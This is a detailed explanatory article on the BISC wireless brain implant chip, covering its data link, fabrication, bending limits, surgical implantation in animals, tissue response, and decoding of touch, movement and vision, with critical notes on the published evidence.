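| Channels | Samples a second, each | Millions of bits a second | Multiple of BISC's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8,475 | 108 | 1 |
| 65,536 | 8,475 | 6,943 | 64 |
| 65,536 | 1,000 | 819 | 7.6 |
| 16,384 | 1,000 | 205 | 1.9 |
| 8,678 | 1,000 | 108 | 1 |

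This kind of radio can't stream data from every electrode at the present rate. Each bit would last 0.14 nanoseconds, about a ninth as long as one of BISC's pulses. Even if the pulses could be that short and still use 39 picojoules each, they would consume about 135 milliwatts, twice as much as the whole implant does now.

Local field potentials (LFPs) need far fewer samples. *A Fully Implantable Wireless ECoG 128-Channel Recording Device for Human Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2018) describes a surface implant that samples each channel 1,000 times a second, and the 32-channel implant in *Benchmarking signal quality and spatiotemporal distribution of interictal spikes* uses the same rate.

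Sampling each channel 1,000 times a second captures frequencies up to 500 hertz, well above the 190 hertz where Jung and colleagues end their high gamma band. At that rate, BISC's link could carry 8,678 channels, about 13 per cent of the electrodes. It could instead cover the whole array at once by carrying one electrode from each of the 16,384 pixels at about 530 samples a second, which would capture frequencies up to about 265 hertz.

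The present chip can't do either, because it connects only 256 pixels at a time and its filters would let in too much noise at such low sampling rates. A version for LFPs would need narrower filters, and amplifiers that use less power so that it stays within the heat limit.

### The relay station

The headstage is a stack of four circuit boards that measures 75 by 75 by 45 millimetres and weighs 151 grams. The data antenna is closest to the head, followed by the power coil, the radio circuits and the amplifier that drives the coil. The team built the headstage from off-the-shelf parts.

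An ordinary HDMI cable, up to 5 metres long, joins the headstage to the processor module. It supplies the headstage with 12-volt power, carries commands to it, and carries neural data back. The headstage flips the voltage on the data line each time it detects a burst, so the processor module reads a change as a one and no change as a zero.

The processor module has an ARM processor and programmable logic on one chip. The ARM processor runs Linux and handles storage and networking. The programmable logic, which is circuitry that engineers can reconfigure through software, receives the incoming bits and issues commands at exact times. Linux alone might respond slightly late, and at 108 million bits a second a short delay would lose data.

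The implant accepts seven instructions. Four are for powering on the amplifiers, recording, stimulating and halting. Two load settings, and one reads them back. Researchers normally use a graphical program on their computer, which sends requests to the module over Ethernet or Wi-Fi in the same format that many websites use. Python software on the module translates the requests into instructions for the chip. The module can also save recordings to a memory card. At full rate, the samples alone take up about 39 gigabytes an hour.

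Columbia Engineering describes this arrangement as a wireless network connection from any computer to the brain. For now, the subject has to wear a headstage about the size of a large stack of matchboxes and stay within a cable's length of the processor module. The team plans to shrink the headstage by putting its electronics on a single board, connected by two cables to a small wearable antenna. A custom chip could later replace most of the separate parts.

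The relay station also works with only one implant at a time. Surgeons could place several chips at least 5 millimetres apart, but a researcher would have to move the headstage over each one to switch it on, so the set-up couldn't record two brain areas at once.

### Raw data or decoding on the chip

BISC transmits every sample it takes, and computers outside the head decode the signals. An implant could instead decode the signals itself and transmit only the result. A speech decoder might reduce more than a thousand channels to 40 numbers at a time, so the radio would have far less to send, but the processor would generate heat inside the skull.

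Eichler and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight wireless implants, including BISC and a Neuralink device. They first adjusted each design to 1,024 channels and then estimated what would happen as the number grew. For a simple radio like BISC's, the power needed is:

power = channels × samples a second × bits per sample × energy per bit

Doubling the channels doubles the radio's power if the energy per bit stays the same. If each new channel comes with its own share of radio and control circuits, the chip's area grows in proportion to its power, and the chip stays within the heat limit. But this amounts to implanting more chips, and it covers more and more of the brain's surface. If the existing radio can serve the new channels, the chip's area grows more slowly than its power, and all eight designs eventually overheat.

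A more sophisticated radio could pack several bits into each pulse by varying the wave's strength and timing. Eichler and colleagues estimated that a realistic version would double the number of channels on average and a perfect one would quadruple it, but streaming all of BISC's electrodes would require a 64-fold increase.

On-chip decoding did no better. The team tested two neural networks that other researchers had trained to turn surface recordings into speech. One was a multilayer perceptron, a basic network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The other was a larger convolutional network, which detects local patterns. Both originally took 128 channels, and the team enlarged them as it added channels. Its power estimates covered only multiplication and addition, not memory or wiring, so a real chip would need more power.

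At 1,024 channels, five of the eight implants had enough power for the perceptron. Only BISC and a light-based implant from the same group could run the convolutional network. The implants that could run each network had an average maximum of about 1,800 channels for the perceptron and 1,400 for the convolutional network. A better radio could reach 1,800 channels with roughly the efficiency engineers already achieve, so it looks like the better option for modest growth.

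The size of the network BISC could run depends heavily on which power figure is used. If the chip draws 38.8 milliwatts, it has about 19 milliwatts left under the stricter heat limit, enough for about 375 of the multiplying units that Eichler and colleagues modelled, but no network would fit if it draws 64 milliwatts, because that leaves no power to spare. The estimate assumes circuits with 45-nanometre features, which are more modern than BISC's 130-nanometre circuits.

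Splitting a network between the implant and the wearable unit raised the perceptron's channel limit by only about 20 per cent on average and did not raise the convolutional network's limit. A network's middle layers often produce more numbers than its last layer, so splitting it there gives the radio more to send.

Eichler and colleagues then combined several savings: ignoring uninformative channels, splitting the network and using 12-nanometre circuits. With 2,048 channels, the implants could hold a perceptron 72 per cent of its full size on average, but this fell to 6 per cent with 8,192 channels. The team did not test how well the smaller networks would decode speech.

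With raw data, researchers can also reanalyse recordings using methods that didn't exist when they made them, and they can replace a decoder outside the head without surgery. Decoders often need retraining as the tissue around an implant changes. In the on-chip design that Eichler and colleagues modelled, the network's learned values are stored in read-only memory, which nobody can update once the chip is implanted.

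## Making, implanting and replacing the chip

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a commercial chipmaker, makes BISC's circuits in a 0.13-micrometre process, which can put digital logic, analogue circuits and higher-voltage transistors on the same chip. The chips leave the factory without electrodes and far too thick to bend. Engineers at Columbia and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory add the electrodes, remove most of the silicon, coat both sides with polymer and cut the chips apart.

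### Adding the electrodes

Columbia's engineers work on pieces of wafer that hold 16 chips each, while Lincoln Laboratory processes whole 200-millimetre wafers. Both start at the front of the chip, which TSMC has sealed with silicon oxide and silicon nitride.

At each electrode site, the engineers etch through this seal with a plasma and dissolve the aluminium beneath it, down to a layer of tantalum. Tantalum quickly forms an oxide, so they remove it with argon ions and deposit 240 nanometres of titanium nitride in the same vacuum chamber. They spread liquid polyimide over the front and bake it at 350 °C for half an hour, leaving a film 2.5 micrometres thick. They then reopen the electrode sites with an oxygen plasma and deposit a second layer of titanium nitride, 360 nanometres thick, on top of the first.

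Titanium nitride has a rough surface, so a small electrode has a large area in contact with fluid. A smooth gold electrode of the same size has an impedance of 3.1 megohms at 1,000 hertz, about fifteen times that of BISC's electrodes, according to the *Nature Electronics* article. Low impedance matters because the electrodes also serve as capacitors. Titanium nitride also sticks well to the chip, which matters for an implant that stays wet for months.

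### Grinding and etching

Most of a chip's silicon only supports the circuits, which occupy a thin layer at the front. The deepest part of BISC's circuitry sets a minimum thickness of 10 micrometres, according to Jung and colleagues' preprint. The team reached 15 micrometres by etching but settled on about 25, which was safe even with mechanical grinding.

For the small pieces of wafer, the engineers saw the chips apart, glue each one face down to glass, then grind and polish its back. Grinding leaves tiny cracks below the surface. Silicon is too brittle to stretch and relieve the stress around a crack, so when the chip bends, stress builds up at the crack's tip and can drive it right through the silicon. Removing the damage takes extensive polishing.

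The team thinned whole wafers with a mixture of hydrofluoric, nitric and acetic acids instead of grinding them. The nitric acid oxidises the silicon and the hydrofluoric acid dissolves the oxide. The engineers glue the wafer face down to a second wafer, clamp a sealing ring around the edge and stir the acid over the exposed back. The acid removes 4.28 micrometres a minute. The engineers have to monitor the thickness closely, because one extra minute at the end would remove a sixth of the remaining silicon.

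A laser then cuts lanes 100 micrometres wide through the silicon. The engineers coat the back with 10 micrometres of parylene C, a polymer that forms from vapour at room temperature. A second laser cut, 60 micrometres wide, runs down the middle of each lane and leaves a 20-micrometre border of parylene around every chip. A solvent dissolves the glue and releases the finished chips.

Jung and colleagues estimate that a 200-millimetre wafer devoted entirely to BISC would yield up to 200 devices. Dividing the wafer's area by the chip's gives 218, but chips at the rim would be incomplete, and only about 190 whole 12-millimetre squares fit on the wafer. The estimate is therefore a rounded upper limit that doesn't allow for faulty chips. Columbia Engineering describes the implants as easy to manufacture at scale. That is true of TSMC's part of the work, but the cost of an implant will also depend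 on how many chips survive thinning, coating and cutting.

### How far the chip can bend

A plate's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness:

*B* = *Et*³/12(1 − *ν*²)

Here *B* is the bending stiffness, *E* measures how strongly the material resists stretching, *t* is the thickness and *ν* describes how much the material narrows when stretched. Halving the thickness cuts the stiffness to an eighth. Jung and colleagues added the stiffnesses of the polyimide, wiring, silicon and parylene and got about 130 micronewton-metres.

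A thin, wet sheet clings to a curved surface because surface tension pulls the two together. In the preprint's model, the sheet wraps around the surface by itself if the radius of the curve is at least:

*r* = √(*B*/2*γ*)

The minimum radius is about 30 millimetres if *γ*, the surface tension of water, is 72 millinewtons per metre. The cortex in the regions the team studied also has a radius of about 30 millimetres, so the chip is at the limit. The calculation probably makes the chip look more flexible than it is, because adding the layers' stiffnesses treats them as free to slide over one another, when they are stuck together. A chip also wrapped itself around a wet glass beaker with a 30-millimetre radius, which is more convincing than the calculation.

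Ken Shepard, who led the engineering, compares the implant to a piece of wet tissue paper. The chip does conform this way to the gently curved top of a fold in the cortex, but it can't follow the surface down into the grooves, where the radius of curvature can be as small as 1 millimetre. Jung and colleagues calculate that a plain parylene film 5 micrometres thick could follow those curves.

Bending also stretches one side of the chip and compresses the other. The strain, or fractional change in length, is *d*/*r*, where *d* is the distance from the layer that keeps its original length and *r* is the bend radius. Nearly flawless silicon breaks at a strain of about 1 per cent. Silicon 15 micrometres from the unstretched layer reaches that strain at a bend radius of 1.5 millimetres.

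The *Nature Electronics* article gives a bending radius of about 1 millimetre, provided that thinning leaves few defects. The preprint gives a more practical figure of 10 millimetres for chips made with the team's actual process. The chip lies face down on the brain's convex surface, which stretches its back, the side that grinding damages. But at a radius of 30 millimetres the strain is only about 0.05 per cent, a third of the strain at 10 millimetres. The team has never seen a chip break inside an animal, and the main danger is handling during surgery.

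### Three published volumes

The published volumes for BISC differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they include different layers. *A Minimally Invasive High-Bandwidth Wireless Brain-Computer Interface Platform*, the thesis of May 2024, uses a thickness of 25 micrometres:

12 × 12 × 0.025 millimetres = 3.6 cubic millimetres

That is the thickness of the silicon alone. The wiring on top brings the chip to about 40 micrometres, and the polymer coatings bring it to about 50:

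12 × 12 × 0.05 millimetres = 7.2 cubic millimetres

The journal article and the September 2024 thesis, *A Wireless, Minimally Invasive, Subdural-Contained Brain-Computer Interface with High Spatiotemporal Resolution*, both use this figure. It is the right one for an implant because the coatings also take up space in the head. Columbia Engineering's press release gives "approximately 3 mm³" and a thickness of 50 micrometres, which are inconsistent because a chip of this width with that volume would be only 21 micrometres thick. The 3 mm³ figure may be the first thesis's figure rounded down.

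Even 7.2 cubic millimetres is slightly low for chips that Columbia finishes one at a time, because the engineers leave about a millimetre of parylene around the edge as a handle, which adds roughly half a cubic millimetre.

### Sliding the chip under the dura

The team sterilises each chip with ethylene oxide gas. The surgeon then removes a piece of skull about 25 by 23 millimetres, roughly four times the area of the chip, next to where the chip will go. The surgeon lifts the dura away from the brain, makes a straight cut in it and slides the chip sideways through the cut, electrodes down. This leaves the cut and its stitches beside the implant instead of on top of it. Unlike the canister of a conventional wireless implant, BISC needs no permanent gap in the skull, so the surgeon can put the bone back.

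The chip is too flimsy to push on its own, so surgeons carry it on a commercial strip electrode, a narrow, flexible device normally used for recording. In the pig, they made a 15-millimetre cut in the dura and first used the strip to find the patch of cortex that responded most strongly to stimulation of the body. They then used the same strip to carry the chip to that spot. Before closing, they brought the relay station, wrapped in a sterile drape, to the table and checked that the chip could record and stimulate. They closed the dura with watertight stitches and fixed the bone in place with absorbable, non-metallic plates.

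The monkey in the vision experiments, a 19-year-old male macaque, had a more involved operation. The headstage has to be close to the chip, so the surgeons clamped and removed some muscle at the back of the head to leave the top of the skin 1.5 to 2 centimetres from the implant. They also increased the monkey's breathing rate before cutting the dura, a standard way to shrink the brain slightly and leave more room. They tested the chip before closing the dura and again before closing the skin.

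The article lists a strip electrode as the insertion tool for both species, but the preprint's detailed methods list a guide made for deep brain stimulation as the tool used for the monkey. The preprint also gives the length of the cut in the monkey's dura as 1.8 millimetres, which is almost certainly a misprint because the chip is 12 millimetres wide.

The monkey in the movement experiment didn't have this surgery. It already had a permanent 4-by-2-centimetre opening in its skull and dura, with a removable glass window. The team glued a chip to the window and screwed it into place. Those recordings show that the electronics work on a living brain, but they don't test the implantation method.

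### Replacing a chip in ten minutes

After several months, the surgeons reopened one monkey's skull, cut the dura along the old incision, pulled the chip out with graphite forceps and slid in a new one. The replacement took less than ten minutes. Jung and colleagues present this ease of replacement as a major advantage over other invasive implants, and it is a strong practical argument for BISC. The chip has no wires to disconnect and no needles to withdraw from the cortex, so a patient could in principle receive a better version later.

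One successful replacement can't show how often the procedure would go wrong. The ten-minute figure probably doesn't include anaesthesia, preparation and closing up, and the patient would still need another operation on the skull. The article's main text also doesn't state whether the first chip had failed, which would help show how long the implants last. The published recordings from this monkey's visual cortex, which continue until day 64, all come from the replacement.

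### The small slit

According to the article's conclusion, the team expects to move to an easier operation, in which the surgeon would make only a small slit in the skull and dura and slide the chip underneath. The published animal operations all used larger openings. The press release does not make this difference clear, quoting Brett Youngerman, the neurosurgeon on the project, as saying that the implants "can be inserted through a minimally invasive incision in the skull".

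The chip's width limits how small the slit can be. Curling a 12-millimetre chip to its practical limit, a radius of 10 millimetres, would only narrow it to 11.3 millimetres. An opening of that size would still be a large improvement on removing a piece of bone 25 by 23 millimetres. But the surgeon would see less of the brain and its blood vessels while sliding the chip in, and the insertion tool probably injured the pig's cortex even through a wide opening. The team would need to test whether a smaller opening makes such injuries more common.

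### The pig's brain after five weeks

Five weeks after surgery, the team removed the pig's brain and examined thin slices from under the chip, from near its front edge, and, for comparison, from the occipital cortex at the back of the brain. They stained the slices with haematoxylin and eosin to show the tissue's general structure, for NeuN to mark neurons, and for Iba1 to mark microglia, the brain's resident immune cells.

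The first two stains showed no noticeable damage under the chip. Iba1 showed a mild immune reaction called microgliosis, an increase in microglia or in their activity. It extended through the full depth of the cortex and into the white matter beneath, although the chip had touched only the surface. Jung and colleagues attribute a small lesion on the cortex, near the edge of the chip, to the strip electrode they used for insertion.

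These are encouraging results for an early test. If the explanation for the lesion is right, a softer or thinner insertion tool might prevent it. But the occipital slices came from a part of the brain the surgeons had not exposed, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the chip from those of the operation. An animal that had the same surgery without a chip would be a better control.

The results from the pig also don't show what regular use does to the tissue, because the article describes one recording session in this animal, two weeks after surgery. A patient might power the chip, and so warm the cortex, for many hours a day.

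### The capsule that grows around an implant

Over longer periods, the body tends to wrap any implant in fibrous tissue. Yan, Kameda and colleagues placed silicone electrode arrays under the dura of six beagles for six months (*Minimal Tissue Reaction after Chronic Subdural Electrode Implantation*, 2020). The tissue between the array and the dura grew to an average thickness of 1.18 millimetres, while the layer between the array and the brain averaged 0.17 millimetres. The numbers of neurons, astrocytes (supporting cells) and microglia in the cortex beneath the array did not differ significantly from those on the other side of the brain.

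Six months may be too short to judge safety, although the beagle study described it as long enough because major changes after that are rare. *Chronic subdural electrocorticography in nonhuman primates by an implantable wireless device* (Yan, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports on arrays left in two monkeys for 15 months. The layer on the brain side averaged 0.66 millimetres, almost four times as thick as in the dogs. The neurons looked normal, but astrocytes and microglia had reacted in the uppermost part of the cortex. Of the 64 electrodes, 62 still worked, but the average signal had fallen by about 20 per cent in one monkey and 40 per cent in the other. The studies used different species and arrays, so time may not explain the whole difference.

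For BISC, even a thin capsule could be a serious problem, because it would blur the fine detail that the dense electrodes are there to record. If tissue conducts evenly, a voltage pattern that repeats every *λ* millimetres along the cortex shrinks by a factor of e^(−2π*z*/*λ*) at a height of *z* millimetres above it. The fraction left after crossing a capsule would be roughly:

| Distance over which the pattern repeats | Capsule of 0.17 mm, as in the dogs | Capsule of 0.66 mm, as in the monkeys |
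|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 77% | 35% |
| 1 mm | 34% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 mm | 12% | 0.03% |

The monkeys' electrodes were a millimetre wide and at least 2.5 millimetres apart, so they couldn't have detected the loss of finer patterns. A 20 to 40 per cent fall in their overall signal could therefore accompany a nearly complete loss of the detail that BISC is meant to capture.

BISC may provoke a thinner capsule. The monkeys' arrays were 0.7 millimetres thick, 14 times as thick as BISC, and pressed a dent into the brain. They also had leads running to a case on the skull, while BISC isn't attached to the bone. The team's BISC maps of the visual field changed little between days 36 and 62, so a thick capsule probably didn't form during those weeks. Nobody has published a measurement of the tissue around a BISC chip after six months or more.

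A capsule on the dura side would instead push the headstage about a millimetre farther from the chip, making the power link slightly less efficient. Yan and colleagues suggest that cutting the dura is a major cause of this thickening. Replacing a chip means cutting the dura again, so each upgrade could leave more scar tissue. However, the arrays slipped easily out of their capsules in both the dogs and the monkeys, which is a good sign for removing the chip.

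### Keeping water out of a bare chip

The studies in dogs and monkeys can't show how long BISC's electronics would last, because both used devices with titanium cases around their circuits. Titanium keeps out almost all water, and pacemakers use it to last for years. BISC can't use such a case because the metal would cover its electrodes and block its power and radio links.

Polymers are much weaker barriers. Water vapour slowly passes through polyimide and parylene, but this does little harm while the film sticks firmly to the chip, because the water has nowhere to collect. If the film lifts, a pocket of liquid can form beneath it and pick up salt from the body. Current can then leak between neighbouring wires, and the metal corrodes. Corrosion is usually faster when the circuit is on, because the voltage drives the chemical reactions.

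BISC's circuits also have protection beneath the polyimide, where TSMC's oxide and nitride layers still cover most of the wiring, and from the silicon behind them. The electrodes are the obvious weak points because the engineers had to cut through every protective layer to make them. Each has a perimeter of 56 micrometres, so the 65,536 electrodes together have about 3.7 metres of edge where fluid might enter. A leak at one electrode might disable only a single pixel, but a leak that reached the controller, the radio or the power circuits would stop the whole implant.

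Engineers usually test coatings by leaving powered devices in warm salt water and watching for leakage or failures. They often raise the temperature to speed up the test, assuming that ageing doubles in speed for every 10 °C. At 67 °C, a coating would then age eight times as fast as at body temperature, so 15 months of testing would simulate ten years. But heat can also cause failures that would never happen in the body. The main text of the *Nature Electronics* article reports no soak test or accelerated-ageing test of the finished chip.

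A test for BISC would also have to include stimulation, which drives far more current through the electrodes than recording does and could damage the titanium nitride or loosen the polyimide around it. Repeated bending could also loosen a coating that survives in a still bath. At 70 heartbeats a minute, the brain pulses about 37 million times a year, and the chip moves slightly with each pulse.

The chip that surgeons removed from the monkey had spent several months in its body. Examining that chip under a microscope could provide some early evidence of whether the metal corrodes, the silicon cracks or the polymer lifts. The article's main text doesn't describe such an examination.

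## Decoding touch in a pig and movement in a monkey

BISC's developers also tested decoding in two experiments that were shorter and simpler than their work on vision. They identified which part of a pig's body had received an electrical pulse, and they tracked a monkey's arm movements. Both experiments used 256 channels spread over the whole array, so neither tested whether the chip's closest electrode spacing adds information.

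### Pulses to the leg and snout

The pig was a young female with a chip over the sensorimotor cortex on each side of her brain. Two weeks after surgery, the team anaesthetised her again and put needle electrodes under her skin at five sites. One was over the median nerve, which runs down the foreleg. The other four were at the top, bottom, inner side and outer side of the snout. Pigs have a large area of cortex devoted to the snout.

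According to Jung and colleagues' preprint, a stimulator delivered 2.79 pulses a second, each lasting 0.3 milliseconds. The team raised the current in 0.5-milliampere steps until the pig twitched, and recorded about 200 responses from each site.

Each pulse sends signals up the nerves to the somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch. The cortex responds with a brief series of voltage peaks and troughs, called a somatosensory evoked potential. Other brain activity partly hides this response in a single recording. Averaging many recordings shrinks that activity but preserves the evoked potential, because only the evoked potential has a fixed timing relative to the pulse.

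The team averaged 100 responses from each site. The *Nature Electronics* article reports that the peaks came at about the same times as in earlier studies of pigs. Their positions on the array also matched the known map of the pig's somatosensory cortex.

Researchers know roughly what these responses should look like, so the responses are a convenient test for new electrodes. *Sub-Scalp EEG for Sensorimotor Brain-Computer Interface* (2025), for example, uses them to study the spatial resolution of electrodes under the scalp.

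### Identifying the site from one response

A decoder has to identify the site from a single response, without averaging. The team used 100 responses from each site and the 158 channels that never saturated. It ignored data recorded more than 50 milliseconds after the pulse, because a timing signal sent to the relay station at 55 milliseconds caused interference. At about 2,110 samples a second per channel, each response contained roughly 16,600 numbers.

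Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens this list. It treats each response as a point in a space with 16,600 axes, one for each number. It finds the direction in which the 500 points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Many channels carry similar signals, so far fewer directions can capture most of the variation. The team kept enough directions to account for 80 per cent of the variance, a measure of the total spread.

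A linear discriminant classifier then assigned each response to a site. This method assumes that the responses from each site form a cloud around their own average, and that all five clouds have the same shape. For a new response **x**, it calculates the distance *d* to the centre **μ** of each cloud:

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

The matrix **Σ** describes the shape of the clouds. Its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where responses from the same site vary a lot. The classifier chooses the site with the smallest distance.

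To test the classifier on responses it had not learned from, the team divided the 500 responses into ten groups, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. The classifier was right 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It made 11 errors, with no more than three for any site.

### Why the pig test was easy

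The pulses were strong enough to make the pig twitch, and the decoder was given the exact time of each one. It only had to distinguish between five sites, and the pig was under anaesthesia, so she wasn't moving around or paying attention to anything else. Natural touch is usually weaker and more varied, and a practical decoder would also have to detect when each touch began.

The experiment's design may also have helped the classifier tell the sites apart. At 2.79 pulses a second, 200 responses take 72 seconds. The team appears to have stimulated one site at a time, so each site's responses probably came from one short stretch of recording. If the depth of anaesthesia changed between those stretches, the classifier could have used that change to identify the site. Running the same analysis on the 50 milliseconds before each pulse would test this, because accuracy should fall to about 20 per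 cent if the classifier relies only on responses to the pulses. The published analysis doesn't include this check.

Current from the pulse can also reach the chip through the body without involving the brain. The team left out the first 5 milliseconds when mapping the peaks, which would avoid most of this interference, but the preprint doesn't specify whether they also did so for the classifier. The team also seems to have run PCA on all 500 responses before dividing them into groups. That would let the test data influence the model, but probably only slightly, because PCA doesn't use the site labels.

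These problems are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the timing and position of the responses matched earlier studies. The experiment is good evidence that the chip was still recording real brain activity two weeks after surgery, clearly enough to distinguish single responses. However, the 97.8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well BISC would decode ordinary touch.

### Reaching for a wand

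The movement experiment was harder because the monkey was awake and chose when to move. In this short-term test, the chip was on the monkey's glass skull window instead of implanted under the dura. It lay across the central sulcus, the groove between the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement, and the primary somatosensory cortex. Most of the electrodes were on the motor side.

The monkey, an 11-year-old male macaque, sat in a chair while an experimenter held out a wooden wand at about the limit of his reach. He had learned to grab the wand and pull his arm back for food. He was given no start signal, and most of the time he didn't reach. The team got 44 clean reaches in about six minutes of data.

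Three cameras filmed the arm. DeepLabCut, a program that uses a neural network to track body parts in video, located the wrist 60 times a second. The wrist was sometimes out of the cameras' view, especially when the monkey pulled his arm back under a metal plate on the chair. The team filled these gaps with estimated positions, so the "observed" velocity that the decoder had to match was partly an estimate.

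### From voltages to 13,680 inputs

The team used the 180 channels that stayed free of saturation in every session. Recordings from these channels contained a strong rhythm at about 3 hertz, which matched the monkey's heart rate of 180 beats a minute. The team's other animal recordings didn't have this problem. The rhythm may have appeared because the brain was pulsing against a chip fixed to rigid glass, whereas an implanted chip can move with the brain.

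The team used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to split the 3 to 12 hertz band of the recordings into components. Each component is one pattern over time that appears in different channels at different strengths. The team then subtracted five components, chosen for their power at 3 hertz. Blocking frequencies near 3 hertz would also have removed brain signals.

It then calculated four values for each channel: the strength of the beta, low gamma and high gamma bands, and the local motor potential, which is a slow voltage averaged over 50 milliseconds.

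Brain activity can come before or after the movement it relates to, so the decoder received each measurement at 19 different times. These ran from 0.47 seconds before the moment it was decoding to 0.47 seconds after, in steps of 52 milliseconds. The number of inputs was therefore:

180 channels × 4 measurements × 19 times = 13,680

The decoder multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results to estimate the wrist's velocity. It made ten estimates a second, so six minutes of data provided at most about 3,600 training examples. The decoder had almost four times as many weights as examples, so ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly with infinitely many sets of weights, most of which would fail on new data.

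The team used partial least squares regression to avoid this. Like PCA, it replaces the inputs with a small number of combinations. It chooses the combinations that vary most closely with the velocity, whereas PCA chooses those that vary most, even if they have nothing to do with movement. The team divided the data into five parts, tested on each in turn, and chose the number of combinations that gave the smallest error.

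### What a correlation of 0.53 means

For velocity towards and away from the monkey's body, the decoder's estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the observed values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance that the estimates account for:

0.53² ≈ 0.28

The decoder's estimates therefore accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in velocity. This is clear evidence that the recordings contained information about the movement, but a cursor driven by these estimates would often move at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. The 28 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because the team seems to have used the same five-part test to choose the model and to measure its performance.

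The correlation was 0.50 for up-and-down velocity, but this result is hardly independent of the one for forward velocity. The experimenter held the wand in nearly the same place each time, so the monkey repeated almost the same movement. His forward and upward velocities had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a decoder for one would work almost as well for the other. The decoder couldn't reliably estimate left-to-right velocity, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the wand's position varied too little for it to learn. The experiment can't show whether the decoder would follow the arm to a new target.

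The local motor potential and high gamma contributed most to the estimates, judging by the total size of their weights. The slow signal's contribution is surprising because the chip had already filtered out much of it. Averaging over 50 milliseconds mainly keeps frequencies below about 9 hertz, but the team had set the chip's high-pass filter to 13 hertz. For a simple filter with this cutoff, the fraction of a signal at frequency *f* that gets through is:

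*f* / √(*f*² + 13²)

Only about 8 per cent of a 1-hertz signal would remain. Later processing can amplify what's left, but it would amplify the noise too. The chip's 4-hertz setting might therefore have improved the decoding, though it might also have saturated more channels.

### Half a second of hindsight

The decoder could not have run in real time as built. Nine of the 19 time points it used came after the moment being decoded, so it would have had to wait 0.47 seconds for the last of them. A delay that long would make a cursor or robotic arm hard to steer. Some of the team's filters also ran through the recording forwards and backwards, which requires later data.

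A live version could use only past and present signals, and might be less accurate. Brain activity after a movement begins includes responses to feeling the arm move and the hand touch the wand, and part of the chip lay directly over the cortex that handles those sensations. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the monkey sensing his movement rather than planning or controlling it. That would matter for a paralysed person, whose arm would not move and might not send back any sensations. Retraining the decoder without the nine later time points would show how much it depended on them.

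The team recorded the pig's and the monkey's brain activity and analysed it afterwards, so neither animal controlled a device. People who move a cursor with other brain implants can see when it goes off course and try to correct it. BISC users might do the same, which could make up for some of the decoder's errors, but these experiments can't show how well that would work.

### Three animals, one for each area

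The article's abstract describes reliable chronic recordings from all three areas of cortex, which makes the long-term evidence sound broader than it is:

| Area of cortex | Animal | How the chip was attached | Recordings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | One pig | Implanted under the dura | One session, two weeks after surgery |
| Movement | One monkey | Glued to a glass window in the skull | Short-term test with about six minutes of data |
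| Vision | A different monkey | Implanted under the dura | Many sessions, up to 64 days after surgery |

The abstract's figure of two months in monkeys applies only to the vision recordings. The body of the article describes the movement recordings as "acute", meaning short-term. The pig's chip had been implanted for two weeks before the recording, but a single session can't show whether its signals stayed stable over that time.

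Columbia Engineering's press release refers to "extensive pre-clinical testing" in the motor and visual cortices. For the motor cortex, the published evidence comes from 44 reaches by one monkey. With only one animal for each area, the results can't show how much BISC's performance would vary between brains.

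## Decoding what a monkey sees over two months

BISC's longest test was in the visual cortex of a 19-year-old macaque, the monkey whose first chip the surgeons had replaced. The new chip lay across the border between two visual areas, V1 and V2, and covered part of a third, V4. V1, the primary visual cortex, is where most signals from the eyes enter the cortex. V2 and V4 are later stages, where neurons tend to respond to more complex features. The team recorded for up to 64 days after surgery while the monkey looked at striped gratings, single dots and photographs. They used the gratings to test how much the recordings revealed about an image, and the dots to test whether the signals stayed the same over time.

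### Keeping the eyes still

A neuron in V1 responds to only a small part of the visual field, so the monkey had to keep his eyes still. A titanium post held his head in place while a camera tracked his eyes. He looked at a small red spot in the middle of a screen one metre away, and the images began once he had held his gaze for 0.3 seconds. He earned a drop of juice if he kept his gaze within about 0.95° of visual angle of the spot (about 1.7 centimetres on the screen) until the images ended.

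The team also had to know exactly when each image appeared, so they used a light sensor in the corner of the screen to detect the changes. They recorded the same random digital signal alongside both the sensor's output and the chip's data, then used it to line up the two recordings.

### Thirty gratings in 1.5 seconds

A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. Many neurons in V1 fire most strongly when stripes or edges have a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit close together. A surface electrode pools the activity of many neurons, but its signal can still be strongest for one orientation if enough of the neurons beneath it share that preference.

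Each trial showed 30 gratings at random orientations, one after another, for 50 milliseconds each. The methods section of Jung and colleagues' preprint lists 40 gratings, but 40 would take two seconds, and the same section gives the trial length as 1.5 seconds. The gratings were 6° across and appeared below and to the right of the red spot. The chip recorded from 256 channels spread across the whole array.

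About a third of the channels, mostly over V1, responded more strongly between 20 and 90 hertz while the gratings were on the screen. Part of this response came from the image changing 20 times a second, which produced peaks at 20 hertz and its multiples regardless of orientation. The team removed this part by subtracting each channel's average response across all orientations. The remaining response depended on orientation from about 50 to 200 milliseconds after a grating appeared. This dependence was strong in the gamma band, again mainly over V1.

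### From voltages to 36 probabilities

The team then trained a neural network to identify the orientation of each grating. The network received the signals without any filtering into frequency bands. The team first used principal component analysis to reduce the channels to 96 combinations, which kept 93.4 per cent of the variance. It then took the 200 milliseconds after each grating appeared, in steps of half a millisecond:

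96 combinations × 400 time steps = 38,400 inputs

The decoder was a three-layer convolutional network. It slid short filters along the recording, so it could detect a brief pattern without learning it separately for every moment. It output a probability for each of 36 orientation bins, each 5° wide. The bins covered only 180° because a grating looks the same after half a turn.

The gratings came so quickly that the brain's responses to them overlapped. Three more gratings appeared before the 200-millisecond window closed, and responses to earlier ones were still fading when it opened. The network had to pick out the effect of one grating from this mixture. Each session provided about 300 usable trials, or roughly 9,000 gratings, and the team tested the network on trials left out of training.

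### 2.27 bits per grating

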